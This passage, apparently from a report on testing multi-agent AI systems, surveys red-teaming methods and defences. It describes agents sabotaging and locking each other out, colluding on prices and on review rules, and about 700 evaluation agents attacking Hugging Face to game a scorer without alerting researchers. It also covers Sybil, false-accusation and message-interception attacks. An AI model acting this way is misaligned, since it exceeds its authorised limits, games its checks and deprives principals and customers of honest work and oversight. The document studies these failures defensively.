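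The same success rate can have very different consequences depending on the channel graph, meaning which agents can message which others. Suppose 30% of agents comply with a malicious request, and each agent that complies sends the request to five others. Each of these agents persuades an average of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new agents, so the attack tends to grow until it runs out of agents. If each contacts only two others, the average is 0.6 and the attack usually dies out. A test on a single pair would give a success rate of 30% in both cases.

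Scoring only the reply can also be misleading. The fair's judging agent might refuse to name the judges but write their names in a shared planning file. The judge model scores the refusal 0, even though the catering agent later reads the names in the file. An agent may also agree to a harmful payment that its software then blocks, so the test records a successful attack even though no money is lost.

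Testers can reduce these errors by letting the system keep running after the attacker stops and by scoring what every agent does. The fair's organisers could plant the name of an invented judge and check where it appears the next day. The kaleidoscopic simulations partly follow this approach, since several agents influence each other and each gets its own score. TAMAS also includes messages between agents, but the tester decides at the start which agents are malicious. Neither design measures how often an initially honest agent recruits another.

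### Training one model in both roles

Developers can also train models by having one attack another. Hagendorff and colleagues mention earlier work on fine-tuning models through repeated rounds of attack and defence. In self-play training, such as the 2025 method Self-RedTeam, a single model takes both roles in turn.

In the simplest version, one model writes an attack and then answers it as the defender, and a judge decides whether the answer is safe. An unsafe answer earns the attacker a reward of 1 and the defender −1, and a safe answer reverses the rewards. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward in both roles, so it starts the next round slightly better at both.

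Self-play could keep the attacks from becoming outdated. A defender trained on a fixed list may learn to recognise the items on it, while a self-play attacker loses reward for attacks that no longer work and has to find others. If training reached a point where the attacker could not earn more reward by changing its attacks, the judge would rate the defender safe against every attack the attacker could produce.

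In self-play, if the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of harmful answer, the defender gets no reward for avoiding it. The attacker may also try only a narrow range of attacks. Huang and colleagues found that models asked to invent negotiating tactics mostly produced familiar ones, which other models already handled well. The strategies that worked came from combining the task with unrelated outside material, which self-play doesn't supply unless the developer adds it.

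A defender can also win every round by refusing everything, so developers need to mix in harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them. The finished model has also practiced writing attacks. Before release, developers should test whether that practice makes it more dangerous when someone asks it to attack another model.

Self-play alternates the attacker and defender roles between rounds but usually keeps them fixed within each round. The defender's answer goes to the judge rather than to a third agent, so the model gets no practice at recognising requests it should not pass on. Training this skill would require rounds with at least three agents and a reward that depends on what the last agent does.

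## Testing agents when none is told to attack

The tests in the previous section all have an attacker, such as a model told to attack or an agent with a harmful system prompt. Agents can also do harm when each one is only trying to complete an ordinary task. Suppose one agent at the village fair books the tent for lunch, and another books it for a brass band at the same hour. If each keeps cancelling the other's booking, both events may end up without a tent.

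A safety analysis needs a test condition with no adversary. This condition also makes attack tests easier to interpret. If agents leak private data in 12% of runs with an attacker and 10% without one, the attacker accounts for few of the leaks, so a filter for attacks will prevent few of them.

### Risks that belong to the system

Bisconti and colleagues argued in December 2025 that a small error or bias can grow over many rounds of messages, even if every model works as intended. Each message an agent receives changes the context for its next answer, and that answer changes the context of whoever reads it. This growth doesn't require an adversary, although an attacker can exploit the same mechanisms.

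They define an emergent systemic risk as a property of the group that meets three conditions:

- Evaluations of a single model cannot reveal it.
- It arises from the structure and dynamics of the interaction.
- It makes the system as a whole less safe, reliable or accountable.

The framework is still conceptual and untested, as the paper states, but its three conditions are useful as a checklist. The paper also proposes some measurements, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents.

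The first condition is hard to establish because nobody can run every possible test on a single model. A tester can check a weaker condition by running one agent alone with the same task, tools and surroundings, which is called a lone-agent baseline. If harm is much more common in a group than expected from the baseline, the interaction is a likely cause.

The prediction has to account for the size of the group. If a lone agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs, ten agents that ignored each other would produce at least one violation in about 40% of runs. A tester who compared these two rates might attribute the difference to interaction between the agents, when it came only from having ten agents that could each break the rule.

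### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to migrate a program's backend, the part that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language. All three worked on the same backend, but each had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model.

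With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own.

In a simplified sequence with two of the agents, the first installs its version, written in Rust. The second, which has instructions to use TypeScript and doesn't know about the first, replaces that version with its own. This looks like sabotage to the first agent, so it restores its version and tries to stop whoever is interfering. Its countermeasures really are hostile, which gives the second agent good evidence that it has an enemy. When the second agent retaliates, each agent has become both an attacker and a target, and the retaliation seems to confirm the first agent's mistaken belief that it was sabotaged.

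The role labels from the bank details example don't fit this case neatly. An analyst would look for the earliest message with a harmful request or a false claim, but the three original instructions are all harmless and honest. Removing one of them wouldn't end the conflict, because the other two would still contradict each other. The analyst could name the agent that committed the first hostile act as the originator of the sabotage, but if that agent had been replaced, another might well have acted first. The more useful fix is to stop giving agents incompatible jobs on one server. The harmed parties are the principals who need a working backend and anyone who uses the program.

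Anthropic distinguishes three ways the conflicts ended: by force, where one agent locked the others out; by passivity, where all but one gave up; and by truce, where all agreed on a resolution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the earliest models in the test, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then removed their sabotage, apologised in writing and asked a person to intervene.

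The 98% is based only on how the runs ended. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent first locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a real company's server, the lockout might have done damage before it was reversed. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

A truce can also fail the users the agents work for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest between their versions. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two agents eventually conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. The users had never agreed to a contest, but a tester who counted only truces would record this run as a success.

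### A flooded queue and a price agreement

Agents can also do harm without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The agents didn't need to send each other messages for this to happen, because they shared a queue and each agent's requests reduced the others' chances. Asking often is a sensible tactic for one agent. But if a queue could handle 100 requests a second, three agents sending 30 each would cause no trouble, and a fourth would overload it. A careful tester might notice the habit in a lone agent, but would have to think about the other agents to see the harm to the principals whose jobs never ran. This fits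 the definition of an emergent systemic risk fairly well, though a single run doesn't show how often it happens.

Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to act alike. When 30 agents built on the same model started a programming project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and probably different models. A test using only copies may therefore overstate the problem for an open network, but it could be realistic for a company that runs all its agents on one model.

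In the pricing games, three to eight agents acted as competing sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. In the standard economic model, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If the goods cost $10 and everyone charges $15, a seller who charges $14.99 gets all the customers, so the sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost.

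The agents avoided this price war. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

In a real market, such an arrangement would benefit the sellers' principals and harm the customers, who take no part in the conversation and may not know it happened. A test that only checked whether the agents harmed each other would miss the harm to customers and count the arrangement as excellent cooperation.

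Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers of identical goods should also arrive at the same price, though a lower one. The margin over cost would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic gives no figures for it. Running one agent alone as a baseline doesn't help, because a lone seller is a monopolist and can charge more than competing sellers could. A better comparison would be one agent selling against simple programs that always undercut it.

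Agents can also collude against their own principal's rules. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* ("Bots are entering into collusion"), a Polish newspaper report, describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech. Pairs of agents did sequences of ten tasks and checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after checking the complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so its partner could never see the complete log. The pair earned points for each correct verdict, and between 85% and 94% of the work was correct, so obeying the rule meant losing points. Across ten models, collusion appeared in 94% of the sequences.

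"Collusion" seems too strong a word for some of this. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated openly, and with GPT-5.6 Luna one agent often broke the rule first and the other followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, however, the most common pattern (68%) was for both agents to ignore the rule without discussing it. Two agents that separately reach the same decision may not have influenced each other. Pairing one agent with a scripted partner that always follows the rule would help to separate agreements from coincidences.

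### The message board of July 2026

In the Hugging Face incident, agents communicated on a far larger scale. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but the incident isn't a pure example of agents without orders to attack, because each agent was taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and had instructions to exploit a flaw in a test program.

The main message board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the roughly 1,200 agents over about five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

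According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that seemed impossible and that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

Requests then passed from agent to agent. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, parts of which the recipients often delegated to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. As in Microsoft's worm case, an agent targeted by one message could carry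 the next, but here no outside attacker had started the chain.

Other agents' messages could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The sender had no right to authorise an attack, just as the office assistant had no right to confirm the change of bank details.

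Some agents refused to take part, and others argued against particular tactics, but none alerted OpenAI's researchers, according to Gizmodo's account of the METR report. One agent considered reporting exposed credentials but decided this wasn't its task. Testers should record whether agents report a problem as well as whether they refuse, because a silent refusal does little to protect outsiders from the agents that continue.

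Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in, but this is weaker evidence of peer influence than it seems. That figure counts only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, so it leaves out any that had read the board and left. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were usually stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have tried something similar alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, but they acknowledge that this is hard to know without more experiments.

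The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the logs. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found errors in its analysis and warn that its summaries may have described the agents' behavior too favorably.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training. The company trains some agents to work together on shared tasks, and the habit of communicating seems to have carried over to tasks where they had no permission to do so. If that is right, developers should test a model alongside others even when they plan to run it alone.

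### Ten scripted teammates

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and run the scenario again, which they can't do with the incident itself. The security company Check Point published a follow-up of this kind in October 2026. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by its engineer Laurmaa, describes an agent in a finance team. The agent's instructions prohibited it from opening a certain folder, but the report it had to complete required a file from that folder, so it could obey only by saying it was blocked and asking for help.

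Before each step, the agent read updates from ten teammates on a shared board. The researchers had written all the teammates' messages, which let them run each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. In some conditions, the teammates argued for breaking the rule. In others, they agreed to follow it, then reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same.

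| What the teammates did | Violation rate | Baseline in the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefit outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 98% | 44% |

The arguments lowered violations from 33% to between 9% and 17%, while eight reversals raised them from 44% to 98%. A tester who tried only persuasion would have concluded that bad advice from teammates made the agent safer. A filter that checks one message at a time might also miss the reversals, because it would probably flag an argument for breaking a rule before a routine update from a colleague.

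In more than 400 violations after at least one reversal, the agent never gave a teammate as a reason, and about 90% of the time it gave no explanation. An investigator who read only this agent's log would miss a teammate's influence, which shows up only in a comparison between conditions.

Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, while open persuasion is easier to recognise as pressure. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain what the agent concluded from the information. When the agent did explain a violation, it cited an unverified message claiming that the restriction had been lifted. Eight colleagues opening the folder would make that message more believable, so the agent may have misjudged the evidence about the rule rather than simply followed the crowd. The researchers could test this by adding an official notice that the restriction still applies. An agent that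 had misjudged the evidence should then stop, but one following the crowd might continue.

Check Point, which ran this study, sells a product for controlling agents. The study covers one unnamed model in one scenario, and @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, a Japanese news report, cautions that the 98% holds only under those conditions. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without extra pressure. This let them detect changes in either direction, but the baseline rates therefore aren't estimates for ordinary office work. Still, a rise from 44% to 98% over hundreds of runs is far too large to be chance. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

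The study also lacks a lone-agent baseline. The 44% comes from runs with ten teammates and no reversals. Only if a lone agent opened the folder more often than that, say in 60% of runs, would the obedient teammates have been a good influence. Some of the effect of the reversals would then come from losing that influence.

### Changing one thing at a time

For the double-booked tent, the tester could start with the catering agent alone and then change one thing at a time, as in this table.

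| Condition | Goals | Agents know about each other | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catering agent alone | Lunch at noon | Not applicable | Booking calendar |
| 2. Music agent added | Lunch at noon, band at three | No | Booking calendar |
| 3. Goals conflict | Lunch and band both at noon | No | Booking calendar |
| 4. Agents told about each other | Lunch and band both at noon | Yes | Booking calendar |
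| 5. Direct messages added | Lunch and band both at noon | Yes | Booking calendar and messages |

If the agents cancel each other's bookings in condition 3 but not in condition 4, a sentence in each agent's instructions may be enough to prevent this. Direct messages might let the agents agree on separate times, or agree to take the tent from a third group that has no agent.

Anthropic's conflict experiment roughly matches condition 3, so it shows that sabotage can occur when agents have conflicting goals and don't initially know about each other. It doesn't show how much of the sabotage each factor causes.

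The tester should also run a version of condition 1 in which ordinary software clears the catering agent's booking every few minutes. If the agent fights the software as hard as it fights the music agent, it is responding to obstacles in general. Its developer would then need to fix how it handles failure, and teaching it to cooperate with other agents might not help.

Controls of this kind are also useful for testing channels. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a service while protecting a secret token. On a forum where 24 other agents withheld the solution until they got the token, the coding agents leaked it in 15% of runs and ran an untrusted script in 24%. On ordinary forums the rates were 2% and 0%. The test did include adversaries, but the ordinary forums show that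 access to a forum alone did not cause most of the leaks. The results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every such request in 50 trials, so an average over several models would depend on which ones were included.

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (송, 2026), an article in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, describes an experiment by researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi, McGill and elsewhere with six models and 3,360 tasks. The researchers varied whether another agent advised skipping safety procedures, whether the agent's memory contained earlier violations, and whether a superior ordered it to act first and get approval later. The agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases with none of these factors, 60.1% with two combined and 50.3% with all three.

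If each factor added some risk, all three together should have been the worst. Perhaps the figure was lower because so much pressure at once made the agents suspicious, which might also explain the effect of persuasion in Check Point's test, but the published rates can't establish that. After changing one factor at a time, the tester should at least try the combinations that the real system will contain, such as memory with direct messages if the fair's agents will have both.

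The tester also has to count runs rather than agents, because agents in one group influence each other. Twenty runs with ten agents each provide 20 independent observations, not 200. By that standard, the 1,200 agents on the message board are closer to a single observation. Many runs are expensive when each involves several agents working for hours, but even if 120 runs produced no serious conflict, the true rate could still be about 2.5%.

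## Deciding when agreement among agents is evidence

Ten agents that influence each other give a tester only one independent observation. Similarly, when an agent asks its peers to confirm a claim, their agreement is evidence only if they have separate information and whoever made the claim doesn't control them.

### Three reports about a tent

Suppose the catering agent at the village fair hears that the tent company has cancelled. Cancellations are rare, so the agent starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the claim is true, a probability of about 5%. It asks three other agents, and all three confirm the claim. Each confirms, say, 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so it is four times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one.

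If the three found out separately, from the company's website, its driver and its office, the catering agent can multiply the odds by four for each report:

1/20 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 3.2.

Odds of 3.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 76%. But if all three agents are repeating the same forum post, the second and third reports add no further evidence. The catering agent should then multiply by four only once, which gives odds of 1 to 5, or about 17%.

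Usually the agent won't know which case it is in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three share a source. They would then all confirm a true claim with probability

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.54,

and a false one with probability

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.027.

The first number is about 20 times the second, so the odds rise to about 1 to 1. A 10% chance of a shared source therefore lowers the probability from 76% to 50%. The effect is so large because three independent agents are rarely all wrong, so most false claims that all three confirm come from a shared source.

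Reports from agents that the claimant controls are even weaker evidence. These agents will confirm the claim whether or not it is true, so the odds stay at 1 to 20 no matter how many of them the catering agent asks.

### A false accusation and a fake audit

Two of the attacks that Microsoft Research ran on its live platform show these problems. In the first, the attacker manipulated one agent into falsely claiming in a public forum post that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and add supporting comments, but never posted directly.

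The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Other agents invented supporting details, such as the claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes.

The attacker had made the claim up, so none of the forty-two agents could have observed what it described, and their agreement was not evidence for it. The invented details are worse than simple repetition because they look like new observations. A reader who discounts the tenth agent to repeat a rumour might still believe one that seems to add something new.

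In the second attack, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. All three wrote to the same agent about an audit that didn't exist, and each named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several, so an agent that checked with the other two accounts was still asking the attacker.

Many agents complied. One named five agents it had exchanged private messages with, and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own system prompt.

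Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution, but the agents let the one making the claim choose who would confirm it. Some agents refused to cooperate. One objected that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the messages "social engineering by consensus". Microsoft Research doesn't say how many agents refused or complied, so it isn't clear how common this better reasoning was.

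### One liar, or one witness

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect an unreliable source. In each run, a model made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which route to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might lie.

The liar could be caught because the scouts' reports partly overlapped. If two scouts disagree about the speed of a route, the model can't tell which is wrong. A third scout that has seen the route can settle the disagreement, provided it reports what it saw instead of repeating one of the others.

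Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averaged all the scouts' reports, and the other ignored a scout once contradictions with two others had exposed it as a liar. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents were enough to show that the other was better. For the group to choose correctly, an agent with such a fact had to recognise its importance and mention it, and the others had to believe it despite the apparent consensus.

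Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents that each tossed a coin would reach a majority for the better option about 31% of the time, so the weaker groups did at best slightly better than guessing, and some did worse.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar gap in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Across 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its information in its first message on 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so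 the main problem was getting those facts into the discussion.

### Why more suspicion helps with only one of these

Anthropic argues that making agents more suspicious in general would help with the lying scout but make the hidden-fact task harder. The two situations can look the same to a listener, because in both, one agent contradicts the others. The listener should ignore that agent if it is lying and believe it if it alone knows the decisive fact. A listener that demands more corroboration will catch more liars, but it may also reject a true fact because only one agent knows it.

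When Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. The disagreement seems to have helped groups that settled too early and disrupted those that were already sharing facts well.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, had four agents choose among four rooms. Three contained food, the fourth lost the agent that entered it a point, and only one agent knew which room was bad. When that agent gave an honest warning, agents that challenged it entered the bad room twice as often as those that didn't. The challenge may not have caused the mistake, since a vague warning might be both easier to doubt and harder to follow.

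The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of runs, so they had reason to be suspicious. But it nearly always did so by proposing the bad room, keeping quiet, or going along with a plan that sent someone there. The other agents therefore had better reason to doubt a suggestion than a warning.

The trade-off isn't always strict. In tests from *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one sentence warning agents that extra information might be unreliable recovered part of the accuracy lost to false passages, without measurably lowering accuracy when the passage was true. However, the warning was about a document, so the tests don't show whether a warning about other agents would be as harmless.

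The two problems can also occur together, when the only agent that knows the decisive fact is the liar. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave five agents partial views of an object's movements and asked them where it ended up. When every agent was honest, a majority chose the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When an agent that had seen the final position lied about it, this fell to 14.2%. Of the three models tested, Grok 4.5 did best when all the agents were honest and worst when one lied, so a group that pools evidence well may still be poor at rejecting false evidence.

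### Why copies are weak witnesses

Two agents that never communicate can still make the same mistake. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of one model made similar choices in open-ended work and in naming code branches. In a writing workshop, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

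A fraudulent email that convinces one copy of a model will probably convince another. Three copies that all judge the email to be genuine may therefore be making the same error. Copies are more useful for gathering facts. If one contacts the tent company's driver and another its office, they learn different things, although they may still misinterpret what they learn in the same way.

Using different models helps less than we might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better, then measured how often they made the same errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as

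n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, far more often than if their errors were independent.

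Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference answers. The three frontier models agreed with those answers 91% to 93% of the time, so there were few apparent errors to compare. If some reference answers were wrong, good judges would all seem to be wrong on those items. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

The choice of models still matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But among the six frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same across developers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Adding five smaller open-weight models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups had few errors in common. However, a majority vote of the three best models was right slightly more often than a vote of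 all eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), so adding less accurate judges can lower accuracy even when their errors are more independent.

### Correcting a discussion sentence by sentence

Some defences examine what agents say instead of relying on how many agree. In May 2026, Luo, Zheng and colleagues proposed one called STAR in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*. They tested it on groups of five agents that discussed a multiple-choice question for three rounds and then voted. Two agents were malicious and argued for a particular wrong answer, either separately or in cooperation.

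After each round, a verifier model marks every sentence of each agent's response true or false, gives each mark a confidence score from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for anything false. STAR adds up the confidence scores of an agent's false sentences. If the total exceeds 0.3, STAR inserts the corrections into the response before the other agents read it and excludes the agent from the final vote.

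Luo and colleagues compared STAR with four earlier defences, using three models and 400 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows the average share of questions that the group answered correctly.

| Defence | Method | Separate attackers | Cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| Challenger & Inspector | Agents challenge and review messages | 47.7% | 43.3% |
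| ARGUS | A language model finds and corrects misinformation | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| BlindGuard | Graph analysis isolates suspicious agents | 55.9% | 48.2% |
| G-Safeguard | Graph analysis isolates suspicious agents | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| STAR | A verifier corrects individual sentences | 70.0% | 69.6% |

STAR improved on no defence by an average of 36.76 percentage points. G-Safeguard did better than STAR in three of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack, all on logic questions. STAR roughly doubled token use, while ARGUS multiplied it by almost eight.

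Most of the gain comes from the corrections. With GPT-5-Nano on commonsense questions, for example, groups facing cooperating attackers scored 59.5% with the full defence, 50.3% when the suspicious agents could still vote, and 16.5% without the corrections.

These gains are large, but the questions suit the method. A verifier can check a claim about science or logic against its own general knowledge, and may partly be answering the question for the group. That knowledge would not help it check whether a tent company cancelled this morning. It might mark a true but surprising report as false and exclude the only agent with the correct information.

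Luo and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate for honest agents. With a threshold of 0.3, an honest agent loses its vote if the verifier wrongly marks just one of its sentences false with a confidence of 0.4.

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) found in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that adaptive attackers can defeat defences that rely on embeddings, which represent a message's meaning as a list of numbers.

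### Checking origin, access and control

To judge how much a confirmation is worth, an analyst should trace each report through the logs to whoever made the original observation, then count those observers instead of the agents that passed the report on. If the logs are incomplete, it is safer to treat the reports as having one source. It also helps to ask each agent for its answer before it reads the others', because that answer can't come from the discussion.

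The analyst should then check whether each agent had separate access to the facts. The channel graph lists what each agent can read, and an agent that can read only the forum can't confirm the claims posted there. Adding more such agents won't supply the missing facts. When Yan and colleagues added observers that had seen none of the object's movements, the groups agreed on a wrong answer less often but didn't find the right one more often.

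A tester can measure how strongly an agent's confirmation counts as evidence by posting the same rumour on the forum in every run, saying that the tent company has cancelled, and making it true in only half of them. If the agent confirms the cancellation in 80% of the runs where it happened and 20% of the runs where it didn't, its confirmation multiplies the odds of a cancellation by four. If it confirms the cancellation in 90% of the runs in both cases, its confirmation isn't evidence of a cancellation, however confident it sounds.

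Separate control is harder to establish, because on some platforms one person can register several accounts under different names. The analyst should find out who runs each agent, who can change its instructions and who suggested asking it. An agent checking a claim should choose for itself which other agents to ask, preferably using contact details it had before the claim arrived. Agents with different owners may still be under the same attacker's control, especially if they are copies of one model and the same injected text works on all of them.

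A claim can still be true if its confirmation fails one of these checks. The tent company may have cancelled, and the catering agent can contact it directly.

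## Choosing safeguards for messages between agents

An agent can't properly judge a confirmation without knowing who sent it, and developers can't count on every agent to check. Some safeguards therefore have to be built into the system. Different safeguards act while a message travels, when one agent hands a task to another, when the receiving agent decides what to do, and after the message has begun to spread.

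### Signed messages and verified identity

An attacker who can change messages in transit doesn't have to manipulate the agent that sends them. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker was a language model that intercepted the messages to one agent in a team and sent that agent instructions. It was told the team's task, but not how the team was organised or which models it used. After each exchange, it evaluated how well its last instructions had worked and revised them. The attack was meant to make the team either refuse to answer or produce a particular harmful result, such as an altered answer to a multiple-choice question.

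In a chain of three agents, the attacker altered the answers to 93% of biology questions. When all three agents could talk to each other, the rate was 44%, probably because the others could challenge a wrong answer. But it rose to 95% when the attacker intercepted the messages to the last speaker instead of the second. Making the team refuse was easier and worked at least 89% of the time in every arrangement. These figures are for teams built with AutoGen. The paper gives some conflicting figures for Camel, the other framework in the study.

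The attack also worked on existing software. In MetaGPT, which organises agents as a chain, it succeeded at least 75% of the time, whichever agent's messages the attacker intercepted. In ChatDev, it succeeded 60% to 69% of the time when the attacker intercepted the programmer's messages, but never when the attacker intercepted the simulated chief executive's. He and colleagues point out that ChatDev specifies a goal and an output for each phase of the work, which leaves less room for stray instructions.

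The study didn't test a defence, but digital signatures are the established defence against tampering. The sender's software computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver's software checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails, and the software can discard the message before the model reads it. Each message also needs a nonce, a number the sender never reuses, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine payment order and send it again. The attacker could still delete messages, which would stop the agents' work but not alter their answers.

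Someone also has to vouch that a key belongs to a particular agent. A company that runs every agent can do this itself. For agents from several organisations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a shared framework, which the organisations can agree between themselves or a mediator can set. Without one, each side has to distrust the others by default and contain and verify every interaction. Most of the work of using signatures is therefore administrative, since they take little computation.

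Current security guidance supports these measures. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "insecure inter-agent communication" (ASI07) in its top ten risks for AI agents. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI*, this risk covers messages between agents that an attacker can fake, intercept or manipulate because authentication or integrity checks are weak. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* also mentions a lack of encryption and "semantic validation", which means checking the content of an exchange as well as its sender.

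PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* recommends that both agents authenticate themselves, sign their messages, use nonces and fix the protocol version in advance. It also recommends registries of signed agent cards, the descriptions that agents publish about themselves. PointGuard AI sells such protection, so this is a vendor's advice and not necessarily OWASP's. *OWASP ASI07* lists the zero trust architecture of NIST, the US standards institute, as further reading. That document covers computer networks in general, but its central principle, that a system should not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the network, applies equally well to a request from a colleague's agent.

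A signature proves who sent a message, but the sender may have been manipulated. In the bank details example, the office assistant's "confirmed" message would have carried a valid signature. Signing therefore stops an originator who forges or alters messages, but not one who persuades a genuine agent to write the message.

### Permissions that don't grow when an agent delegates

A manipulated agent does less damage if it can't use another agent's privileges. OWASP lists borrowed privileges as a separate problem, ASI03. In Palo Alto Networks' summary, agents can gain privileges through inherited roles, stored credentials or permissions delegated by accident.

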